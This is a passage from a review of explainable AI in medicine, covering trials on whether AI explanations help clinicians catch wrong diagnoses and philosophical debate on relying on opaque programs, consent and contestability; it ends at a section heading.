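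### Later results that favour visual explanations

A more recent melanoma experiment found a small benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions while a device tracked their eyes. Seeing explanations with the AI's diagnoses raised their accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with seeing the diagnoses alone. The dermatologists also fixed their eyes on more points when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests that disagreement made them look more carefully.

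*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) reports a larger gain. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, with either a black-box AI or one that explained its output. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on diseased and on healthy patients) was 79.1% with the black box and 83.8% with explanations. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease. These figures imply that radiologists with explanations wrongly flagged about 23% of healthy patients, compared with about 32% for the other group. Explanations could have this effect if they let radiologists see when the AI has marked something harmless.

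*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) describes a trial in The Lancet Digital Health on bleeding inside the skull. The trial's design matches that of *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), which appears to be an earlier version of the same study. Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised doctors and trainees each read 50 head scans three times: alone, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and marks on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

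Readers' odds of being right were 1.84 times as high with correct advice and marks as without AI. A reader who is right 80% of the time alone would then be right about 88% of the time. But this figure combines the effects of the advice and the marks, so it overstates what the explanation contributed. Better evidence for the marks is that they reduced under-reliance, especially on difficult scans that did show bleeding. Readers also rated marked predictions as more useful than unmarked ones, but they didn't read the scans significantly faster than without AI.

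Gaube and colleagues conclude that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. This partly reflects how often the AI was right. It gave wrong advice on only ten of 50 scans, so a reader who accepted all the wrong advice would make ten errors, the same number as a reader who rejected a quarter of the right advice. With a less accurate AI, over-reliance could easily be the bigger problem.

### Written reasons

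Since 2025, researchers have also tested explanations written by language models. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed 153 primary care doctors photographs of skin conditions and asked for the most likely diagnoses. The doctors saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. On average, about 79% of the AI's predictions were right.

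The doctors' first choice was correct 11.5% of the time without AI. The prediction alone raised this by about 26 percentage points, and the prediction with written reasons by about 18. Xu and colleagues found that this eight-point gap could be due to chance, so it is safer to say that the written reasons brought no measurable gain. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), a report on the version published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, goes further and says that clinicians performed best without an explanation.

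Wrong AI predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resistance to AI errors, but doctors who are right only 11.5% of the time can't become much less accurate. Accuracy would also stay the same if a doctor replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

Written reasons did bring doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy than it was without AI, even when the AI was wrong. That could be valuable in a clinic, where a doctor who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

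Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found the strongest result in favour of written reasons in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Three groups also received advice from GPT-4, as either a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief comments, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. A control group had no AI advice. The radiologists given step-by-step reasons were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those given the short answer.

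In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong advice about equally often when it came with faulty step-by-step reasons (30.4%) and when it was a short answer (30.6%). They followed correct advice somewhat more often when it came with the steps. These results give little support to the researchers' argument that the reasons helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

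The advice also differed in accuracy. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and in 75% when it gave the short answer, a difference of one case in 20. That alone could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, but it disappeared when they compared only cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. The second comparison is fairer but uses fewer cases, so it could have missed a real benefit.

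The list of five diagnoses had a clearer effect, which was harmful. When its first suggestion and the comments were both wrong, radiologists followed that suggestion 80% of the time. A list may look complete, leading doctors to choose from it instead of considering other diagnoses.

### A trial of misleading explanations

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested the effect of misleading AI explanations on medical students who had finished their foundation courses but not begun their main hospital placements. They randomly assigned 111 students to three groups of 37, which received no explanations, correct AI explanations or misleading ones. Each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, notes that the explanations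 were similar in length and format, and that the misleading ones often used true statements to support a false conclusion.

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence, on a three-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Wrong answers that matched the option the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

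Correct explanations did not significantly improve students' odds of answering correctly, while misleading ones cut those odds by almost two-thirds. The reported figures imply that students given misleading explanations chose the promoted wrong option on about 64% of all questions, compared with about 20% for students without explanations. The most persuasive misleading explanations led 82% of students to choose the wrong option they promoted.

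Correct and misleading explanations raised students' confidence by about the same amount. Students given correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so their confidence did not indicate which answers were wrong.

The trial's results probably apply more to beginners than to doctors. If the questions had five options, which is common in this exam, students without explanations did no better than guessing. They may not have known enough to use a correct explanation or to find the flaw in a wrong one. Teng and colleagues also made every explanation entirely right or entirely wrong, while real ones are often partly right. No group saw the same wrong answers without explanations, so the trial can't separate the harm of a misleading explanation from the harm of wrong advice.

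### Four outcomes side by side

The table below compares the main experiments. A dash means that no separate result is available.

| Task and comparison | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Trust or confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure: heat map added | Slightly more accurate | Slightly more accurate, possibly by chance | – | – |
| Chest X-rays: marked region instead of a typical image | More accurate | About the same | – | Shorter |
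| Melanoma (2024): named features added | – | More agreement with errors, possibly by chance | Both higher | – |
| Brain scans: marks added | Less under-reliance | – | Higher rated usefulness | No saving |
| Skin conditions: written reasons added | – | Little change | Confidence closer to accuracy than without AI | – |
| Radiology cases: step-by-step reasons instead of a short answer | Followed more often | Followed about equally often | Similar rated usefulness | – |
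| Exam questions: AI explanation instead of none | No significant gain | Much less accurate | Confidence higher with either kind | – |

Most of the gains in the table occurred when the AI's advice was correct. The chest X-ray experiment on lung lesions may be an exception, if the AI raised some of the false alarms that radiologists avoided.

### Why higher trust is not better oversight

In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised clinicians' trust in the program by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12%, but hardly changed their accuracy. Developers often present trust as a benefit of explanation, but it can increase without diagnoses becoming much more accurate.

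Trust helps with oversight only if it is higher for correct outputs than for incorrect ones. Chanda and colleagues' program displayed a certainty level for each diagnosis, which should have helped clinicians judge when to be careful. Yet their trust averaged 6.95 out of 10 for high-certainty diagnoses and 6.96 for low-certainty ones. It depended far more on whether they agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.8 when they didn't. A clinician who trusts an AI mainly when it agrees with her will not notice when both are wrong.

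*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) gives an example of clinicians adjusting their trust in response to AI errors. Radiologists used AI with several kinds of explanation to work out how far a cancer had spread. When an explanation let them check individual lesions, their confidence in the AI rose if its findings matched what they saw on the scan and fell if the explanation exposed a mistake. Another kind of explanation earned the most trust because it resembled clinical reasoning, but it took more mental effort to use.

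Studies of trust alone can't show which of these is happening. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (2024), a systematic review, found that explanations increased trust in four of seven imaging studies, had little or no effect in two, and had an unclear effect in one. One of the reviewed studies simply asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations made them more inclined to trust an algorithm.

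More trust in the AI could help the patients of doctors who ignore its good advice, as the brain-scan trial suggests. But a hospital could get the same effect without explanations, by telling doctors to follow the AI more often or by publishing its accuracy, and neither would make doctors better at recognizing wrong outputs.

### Why the results differ

The effect of explanations depends partly on the clinician's expertise. Teng and colleagues' students were easy to mislead, and in Xu and colleagues' experiment, medical students also deferred to the AI more than doctors did. Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians who regularly discussed skin imaging with colleagues gained more from explanations, while those who rarely did such imaging became less accurate when given explanations. An expert can check a claim such as "there are white lines here" against the image, but a beginner may see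 white lines because the program mentioned them.

Experts don't always benefit from explanations, however. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and a map of the image areas that influenced its output. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons were already good at the task, which left less room for the map to improve their accuracy. Averages can also hide differences between people. Nicolson and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. AI predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but the effect of adding explanations varied from one sonographer to another.

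The kind of explanation matters too. The clearest gains came from tasks where clinicians could check the AI's answer against the image, such as finding a lung lesion or bleeding in the skull. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only if they make an answer easier to verify. The exam explanations and the list of five diagnoses gave people more to read but little to check against the patient, and a fluent argument for a wrong answer can make it harder to reject.

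But in Prinster and colleagues' study, physicians could check the marked region against the X-ray and still got three-quarters of the cases wrong when the AI was wrong. One reason may be that a mark draws attention to what the AI found, while the evidence that it missed a nodule or named the wrong disease may be elsewhere on the X-ray. The explanation's faithfulness may also matter, but these experiments rarely varied it, so it's unclear whether a more faithful explanation would have helped.

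The timing of an explanation may also matter. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, more doctors deferred to the AI when they saw its written reasons before making their own diagnosis than when they saw them afterwards. The researchers therefore recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis first. However, the order did not affect final accuracy, and Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis more than late ones. Committing first also takes time, so a hospital might reserve it for difficult cases.

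Many of the available studies can't test any of these explanations. The review that describes the neurosurgeons rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, at low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey of clinicians' opinions, and another tested non-experts. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only correct advice, so its gain in accuracy can't show whether the explanations would help anyone reject wrong advice.

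An explanation's effect on average accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. Xu and colleagues also tested how well 623 members of the public could distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction with written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

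Written reasons added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If *e* is the AI's error rate and the effects stay the same, written reasons give better average accuracy whenever:

4.8(1 − e) > 6.5e

People gain more on average with written reasons than without them if the AI's error rate is below about 42%. In the experiment, the AI was wrong one time in six, and people gained an average of 7.7 points with written reasons and 4.8 without. If it were wrong one time in 20, the gains would be about 11.7 and 7.4. The average advantage of written reasons grows as the AI becomes more accurate, even though they make people worse at rejecting its errors.

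Clinicians may respond differently from the public, but the same calculation applies to any explanation that makes people defer more to the AI. A hospital that cares only about average accuracy might want such an explanation, even if it weakens oversight.

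## Whether a clinician may rely on an unexplained output

In most of these experiments, explanations did little to help clinicians reject wrong advice, which strengthens the case for judging a program by its results alone. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes two sides in this dispute. On the Validation View, a clinician may use an opaque program's output if the program meets the safety and reliability standards for drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she also needs an explanation of why the program produced that output.

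### Arguments that proven accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, although its mechanism is still uncertain.

Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but trials showed that they were wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, even though researchers usually have a theory of why they should work.

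London's argument has three premises:

1. Where doctors know little about the causes of a disease, testing whether something works is more reliable than explaining why it should.
2. Less accurate programs miss disease and send healthy people for unnecessary tests.
3. A rule that favours explainable programs will sometimes favour less accurate ones.

London concludes that such a rule is unjustified in these areas of medicine and could lead to deaths. He also wants trials that compare the program with standard care, regular audits after launch, and a ban on using the program for any task it has not been tested on. These requirements go beyond a good test score, but Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, takes him to mean that accuracy is all that matters.

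London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that the benefits of AI depend on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs, so a preference for accurate black boxes could also harm patients.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, start from reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing something if the belief comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people can trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Jongsma apply this view to dose-AI, an imagined program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that people can establish its reliability without following its calculations, by comparing its results with known answers, checking that small changes to the model do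 not alter the results, examining its record in use, and asking experts. They conclude that staff are justified in believing that dose-AI's dose is right.

Durán and Jongsma add that a second program can't solve the problem of opacity by explaining the first, because the doctor would then need a reason to trust the second. This is a fair criticism of heat maps, but not of a points table, which needs no second program. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, also note that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent, since they elsewhere call transparency necessary for establishing reliability.

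That conclusion covers only what a doctor may believe. Suppose a reliable program detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to prevent an infection, while another waits for symptoms to spare the baby the side effects. Both accept the output and put safety first, so the output alone can't justify either decision.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model, so the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. A user who accepts these reasons will, they say, wrongly feel that she understands the program, and they call this "ersatz understanding". They also expect that requiring explanations by law would exclude some of the most accurate models, because these are hard to approximate. They conclude that regulators should not require explanations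 and should put more emphasis on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion.

Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to prescription drugs. A doctor may know little about the trials behind a drug, but she can rely on the FDA's approval and on other experts who have examined it.

Even if their criticism is right, it shows that post-hoc explanations are a poor safeguard, but it doesn't show that accuracy is enough. They also make an exception for systems that ration care. If a program uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they would prefer an interpretable model even if it is less accurate, because patients should be able to see that the procedure is fair. Explanation then has a purpose besides catching errors, which supports treating it as a separate requirement.

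Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that an approximation can still be useful. Holm compares these explanations to the ideal gas law, which simplifies how real gases behave but helps people understand them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. But scientists have tested the gas law thoroughly and know when it fails, whereas a nurse who reads a list of Shapley values has no comparable way to tell when the approximation fails.

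### What average accuracy leaves out

A program's average accuracy does not show whether a particular patient is an exception. Suppose a sepsis program classifies 95% of patients correctly overall, but only 70% of those who take beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart and can hide the fast pulse of sepsis. This is possible if one patient in 20 takes them and the program is right about 96% of the time for everyone else. A nurse who relies on the average would be far too confident about a patient on beta blockers. If a faithful explanation listed a normal pulse as the main reason for his low score, she might remember the drug and examine him.

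Supporters of validation can reply that the hospital should test the program on patients who take beta blockers and publish the result. That would warn the nurse without explaining any score. But someone first has to suspect that these patients are different, and a hospital can't test every combination of drug, age and disease. Like the program, a doctor who is usually right may be poor at recognising sepsis in these patients.

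In a well-known example, a neural network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital records, but only because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the score to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct.

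London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question. He thinks the hospital should test the program on the exact decision it is meant to support. This is good advice, but a trial that sent patients with asthma home might reveal the problem only after some of them had died, whereas inspecting the model revealed it without putting anyone at risk.

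A system that is accurate at one hospital may also be less accurate at another. Durán and Jongsma accept this and cite Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer treatment program, which was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

A program's accuracy can also decline at the same hospital. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that learns to diagnose more serious cancer in patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the program may still diagnose more serious cancer than these patients have. Doctors may not notice, because a patient who has an unnecessary operation and recovers looks like a success. An explanation that listed the postcode would reveal the error only to someone who knew about the factory. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can expose this kind of overtreatment.

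The comparison with drugs has another weakness. Babic and colleagues point out that most AI devices had reached the US market through substantial equivalence, usually without a clinical trial. A doctor who knows only that the FDA cleared a program therefore has less reason to trust it than to trust an approved drug. The arguments of London and of Babic and colleagues do not yet justify relying on many of the programs already in use, though this does not refute them, since they all want better trials.

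Véliz and colleagues note that a drug such as aspirin has a constant mechanism, while many AI programs change as they receive new data. A trial of last year's version of a program may therefore provide little evidence about this year's.

Medical machines may be a better comparison than drugs. Durán and Jongsma observe that doctors take responsibility for using MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because someone has to know how they can fail. Both points are right, but a specialist can know how a machine can fail without having an explanation of each image. The comparison therefore supports training and transparency more than it supports explaining individual outputs.

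### When the clinician and the program disagree

Suppose a doctor concludes that a breathless patient has heart failure, while a validated program concludes that he has pneumonia and gives no reason. The doctor knows that either she or the program is wrong, but not which. Grote and Berens (2020) argue in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* that using machine learning involves trade-offs. It may make diagnosis more accurate overall, but its opacity makes it hard for a doctor to judge whether a given diagnosis is reliable.

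In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) compare a doctor's disagreement with a diagnostic program to a disagreement between two doctors. The two doctors can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree to order another test. The program can't do this, so the doctor can neither confirm its diagnosis nor explain why it is wrong. Yet she has to justify her final decision, whichever diagnosis she chooses.

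A proposed "rule of disagreement" would let a doctor go ahead if the program agrees with her, but require her to ask another doctor if it contradicts her.

A calculation shows when this rule helps. Assume the patient has one of the two diseases, the doctor is right in 80% of such cases and the program in 90%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, they would disagree 260 times, with the program right in 180 and the doctor in 80. They would agree on the correct diagnosis in 720 cases and on the wrong one in 20.

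The table compares her options. The second doctor is also right 80% of the time overall, and her opinion settles the disagreement.

| Response to disagreement | Correct, of 260 disagreements | Correct, of all 1,000 cases | Second opinions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the program | 80 | 800 | 0 |
| Defer to the program | 180 | 900 | 0 |
| Ask a second doctor whose errors are independent | 208 | 928 | 260 |
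| Ask a second doctor who is right in only half the cases the first gets wrong | 160 | 880 | 260 |

A doctor who ignores the program gains nothing from it. Patients do better if she always defers to it, but her own diagnosis then no longer affects the result. Getting a second doctor's opinion is the best option only if the two doctors don't tend to make the same mistakes. Doctors with the same training looking at the same X-ray may well make the same mistakes, and always deferring to the program would then save more patients than getting a second opinion.

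An explanation could be a viable alternative to the independent second opinion only if it led the doctor to the correct diagnosis in more than 208 of the 260 disagreements. But an explanation might take seconds, while a colleague could take an hour or be unavailable at night. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) also warns that a second physician's review takes resources and can introduce subjectivity.

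Kempt and Nagel defend the rule mainly as a way to keep people responsible for the diagnosis. They imagine a doctor who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees with her but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say the doctor may not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. However, his opinion is still evidence. If he was right much more often than she was, it would be strange for her to ignore it.

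The rule also does nothing about the 20 cases in which the doctor and the program are both wrong. Jongsma and Sand argue in *Agree to disagree* that a doctor should have to justify agreeing with the program as well as disagreeing with it. Agreement is also weak evidence if the doctor saw the program's answer first. Kempt and Nagel warn in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a 2021 blog post about their paper, that she might then fit her diagnosis to the program's, and they suggest software that responds only after she has given her own.

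### More than deference or refusal

A doctor who receives no reasons for a program's diagnosis can still examine the patient again or order a test that distinguishes heart failure from pneumonia. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes, which may show her that the diagnosis depends on one doubtful reading. She can also choose a treatment that is reasonable under either diagnosis until she knows more.

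Another option is to combine the two opinions. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model", in which the clinician and the program each give a probability for every possible diagnosis. Adding the two sets of probabilities and rescaling the totals to 100% gives a joint ranking:

| Diagnosis | Doctor | Program | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 60% | 20% | 40% |
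| Pneumonia | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The doctor would now investigate pneumonia first but keep heart failure in mind. A simple sum uses both opinions instead of choosing between them, but it gives them equal weight even if one is usually more accurate. It also can't use the doctor's knowledge that the program has overlooked something about this patient.

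A doctor overseeing an unexplained output can do more than defer to it or reject it if they have time, another source of evidence, or a colleague to ask. A nurse alone at night with a high sepsis score and a patient who looks well may have none of these. She would have to decide mainly by comparing the harm of unnecessary antibiotics with the harm of untreated sepsis. That comparison would give her a reason for her decision, but she could not judge whether the score was wrong, which is a large part of what oversight is for.

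*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a recommendation that clinicians record why they accept or reject AI advice, giving a reason beyond the advice itself. The nurse could do this by recording her examination findings and the harms she weighed.

### Explaining the decision instead of the machine

The philosopher Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the need for explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A patient facing a double mastectomy needs reasons whether a surgeon or a program recommended it, but a patient whose scan moves slightly down a queue may not need any. On this view, requiring all medical AI to be explainable is a mistake because it would restrict harmless programs along with dangerous ones.

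Robbins also objected that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which reasons are acceptable. He argued that people who know this could write ordinary software that follows those reasons and would not need machine learning. This conclusion goes too far, because recognising a good reason is often much easier than programming a computer to find it. A radiologist knows that the edge of a collapsed lung is a good reason for a diagnosis and that a chest drain is a bad one, but she could not write rules for finding the edge in an X-ray.

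Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, develops the idea that the decision is what needs explaining. He first argues against London, and against Durán and Jongsma, that if good outcomes are what matter, they should measure the accuracy of the final decision, which depends on how people use the program. In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from an AI that was 86% accurate, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates less well with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, because they made less effort with the more accurate one.

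On this argument, weak oversight is a reason for explainability, because people who can't tell when to rely on a program may not benefit from its accuracy. Neither experiment was medical, but the trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who used it suggests that physicians may have the same problem.

As Buijsman acknowledges, existing explanations have rarely solved this problem. He argues that people who see them often can't predict a program's behaviour any better than before, so studies of these explanations did not test what real understanding would do. His argument is a reason to look for better explanations, but a weak basis for requiring the current ones. Hospitals may also be able to improve oversight in other ways, such as with the warnings from the traffic-light trial.

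Buijsman's second argument is that explanations help people deal with mistakes discovered later. People can correct a wrong blood pressure reading in the record without knowing how the program works, but they can't challenge the program's reasoning without knowing it. Developers may also struggle to stop a mistake from recurring if they don't know why it happened. He admits that knowing the cause may not be enough, because it is hard to change one behaviour of a neural network without affecting others.

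He does not conclude that hospitals should ban opaque programs. Instead, he wants to avoid making people mere checkers of outputs. A program whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, such as "this patient has sepsis", leaves the doctor to agree or object. Buijsman prefers roles in which a person reaches the decision on grounds that she can explain herself, and gives three examples:

- **Sepsis:** A program suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce uncertainty. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results.
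- **Breast screening:** One radiologist and one AI read each mammogram separately, instead of two radiologists. As Buijsman describes the Swedish study, women went for further tests if either reader suspected cancer. Screening found more cancers with less work.
- **Health insurance:** A program approves claims that score highly. An employee assesses the rest without AI advice and can explain any refusal.

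These designs reduce the need for explanation but don't remove the program's influence. The sepsis doctor may never consider a disease that the program doesn't suggest. A woman whom only the AI flagged has no explanation for her recall, although doctors can explain her eventual diagnosis. The insurance design works because a wrongly approved claim doesn't harm the patient. A hospital can't copy it by letting a program declare patients healthy, since a wrong all-clear may be the most dangerous error.

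Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque program produces better decisions despite all these problems, his argument from outcomes no longer applies, and only reasons such as fairness and patients' autonomy can count against it. In a 2025 review of the debate, Blackman similarly finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all unexplained medical AI. The FDA accepted IDx-DR on the strength of a trial, which makes it an awkward example for the conclusion about autonomous systems.

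### Whether doctors meet the same standard

Doctors can't fully explain their decisions either. Durán and Jongsma cite a 2019 argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. Zerilli and colleagues reject the critics' assumptions that AI should be more transparent than human decision-makers and that people can effectively inspect human decisions. A radiologist who says she noticed a faint line may have constructed that reason after recognising the disease by instinct. London likewise describes clinical judgement as the work of a neural network in the doctor's head that other people often can't inspect.

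This is a strong reply to anyone who demands a complete account of how a program works. It is weaker against Kempt and Nagel, who say that doctors are expected to cite evidence and medical knowledge that support the diagnosis, not to describe their mental processes. A colleague can look for the faint line and disagree, even if the line was not what first made the radiologist suspicious.

But if supporting evidence is enough, an explanation of the program doesn't have to be faithful to how the program works. Language models can also now cite evidence and respond to objections, which weakens Kempt and Nagel's claim that a program can't exchange reasons. The doctor would still have to check the evidence.

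There are also reasons to treat programs and doctors differently. A program's blind spot may affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, rather than just one doctor's patients. Doctors' years of experience with the mistakes their colleagues tend to make may not prepare them for a program's mistakes, because a program can fail in ways that no doctor would expect.

People may demand less explanation from doctors than from programs, and they also demand much less proof of accuracy. A hospital can run a program on 10,000 old cases before using it, but it could never ask a new doctor to do the same.

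### The 2025 defence of explainable AI

Cinà and colleagues answer seven criticisms of explainable AI, including the argument that trials make explanations unnecessary. They call this a false choice, because a hospital can demand both trials and explanations. Explanations could improve trials by helping developers discard medically implausible models before testing them on patients. The pneumonia network is an example of what such a check can find.

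They also reject the argument that doctors should accept opaque AI because doctors already accept drugs that nobody can explain. They see ignorance of how a drug works as a problem for researchers to solve, not a standard for new technology. They think AI needs closer oversight than other treatments because it can spread quickly, treat some groups unfairly, fail when its input data change, and rely on misleading patterns.

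Testing and monitoring can reveal many of these problems without explanations. A hospital can compare error rates between groups and watch for declining accuracy. The best argument for explanations is that ordinary tests can miss misleading patterns, such as the chest drain. But developers could look for such patterns before anyone uses the program, so a radiologist does not necessarily need an explanation with every X-ray.

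Cinà and colleagues concede that explanations can be wrong, mislead users and lower a program's performance, and that there is no agreed way to measure their quality. They also accept that explanations can't replace testing and generally don't show that a treatment works. They expect less from heat maps than from explanations based on health records, where a reading such as blood glucose has a clear meaning to a clinician.

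Some defenders of AI explanations compare the misuse of explanations to the misuse of p-values, a statistical measure that many researchers misunderstand. Scientists still use p-values, so these defenders recommend better training instead of abandoning explanations. The comparison is only partly convincing. A p-value has an exact definition, and a trained reader can check whether it was calculated correctly, but a trained doctor usually has no way to check whether a heat map accurately shows what influenced the model's output.

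Cinà and colleagues also say that explainability may not be necessary for healthcare interventions in general, and that explanation methods may not yet be mature enough for rules to require them. They suggest that regulators let developers choose a method but ask them to justify the choice. The developer of a sepsis score could do this by showing that nurses who saw the main readings behind the score caught more wrong scores than nurses who saw only the number.

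## Reasons owed to patients and responsibility for errors

A hospital has a reason to show nurses a list of readings if it helps them catch wrong sepsis scores. Patients may have a separate claim to an explanation, even when a clinician has checked the output and it is correct. If they do, explainability serves a purpose that clinician oversight does not.

A patient who asks why a program recommended an operation could get three kinds of answer. The hospital could give her the model's reasons, for example that her age and the size of the tumour led it to rank the operation first. The surgeon could explain her own reasons for agreeing with the program. Or the hospital could give the patient facts about the system, such as the criterion it uses to rank treatments and how it performed in tests. Only the model's reasons require explainability, because facts about the system are a matter of transparency.

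### Informed consent

A patient can give informed consent only if she understands her diagnosis, the reasonable treatment options, and their risks and benefits. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline US doctors. Under its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a doctor must be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options independently, rather than just read out a list of risks that a program generated.

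By that standard, the woman for whom an opaque program recommends removing both breasts may still be able to consent, because her doctor can describe the tumour, the chance of cancer in the other breast and what a smaller operation would involve.

Informed consent is harder to obtain if the doctor's only reason for recommending an operation is that the program is usually right. The doctor can tell the patient this, and the patient can accept the operation on that basis, as patients accept lithium without anyone knowing exactly how it works. The patient then needs facts about the program, including how it performed on similar patients. But if the doctor invents a medical reason to make the advice sound better, the patient has not given informed consent, even if the program was right.

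The FSMB also wants doctors to obtain consent before using an AI tool in a patient's care, and to tell patients when and how they use it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 62.7% of US adults said it was "very true" that being notified of AI use in their care was important. It also cites two UK citizens' juries, each of 18 people who met for five days, that favoured accuracy over explainability in the healthcare scenarios they considered. Someone who would give up an explanation for a more accurate diagnosis may still want both, so the juries' preference doesn't show that patients have no claim to reasons.

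Consent also has practical limits. Liu and Liu point out that a patient may be able to decline an AI tool during an appointment but remain in a queue that another program manages. A hospital could hardly let each patient choose whether a program ranks the whole queue.

### Contesting a decision

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis, and that this determines what kind of explanation they need. They listed four things a patient should be able to find out:

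- which data the system uses;
- how it may be biased;
- how well it performs;
- how the work is divided between the system and health professionals.

Most of the information a patient needs to challenge a decision is about the system. Suppose a program ranks stroke patients for places in a rehabilitation unit by how well it expects them to recover. A patient with a low rank could ask whether the developer tested the program on people her age, and whether a therapist examined her or only read the rank. She could challenge the decision on either point without knowing how the program calculated her rank.

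She might still need the model's reasons to find a mistake that staff would miss among hundreds of entries in her record, such as a false note that she couldn't walk before the stroke. The hospital doesn't know in advance which ranks are wrong, so it would have to explain correct ones too, even those a clinician has checked. But the purpose is still to find errors, with the patient as an additional overseer. Contestability therefore fits the view that explanation matters because it makes oversight work, provided that oversight includes the patient.

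### Values hidden in a ranking

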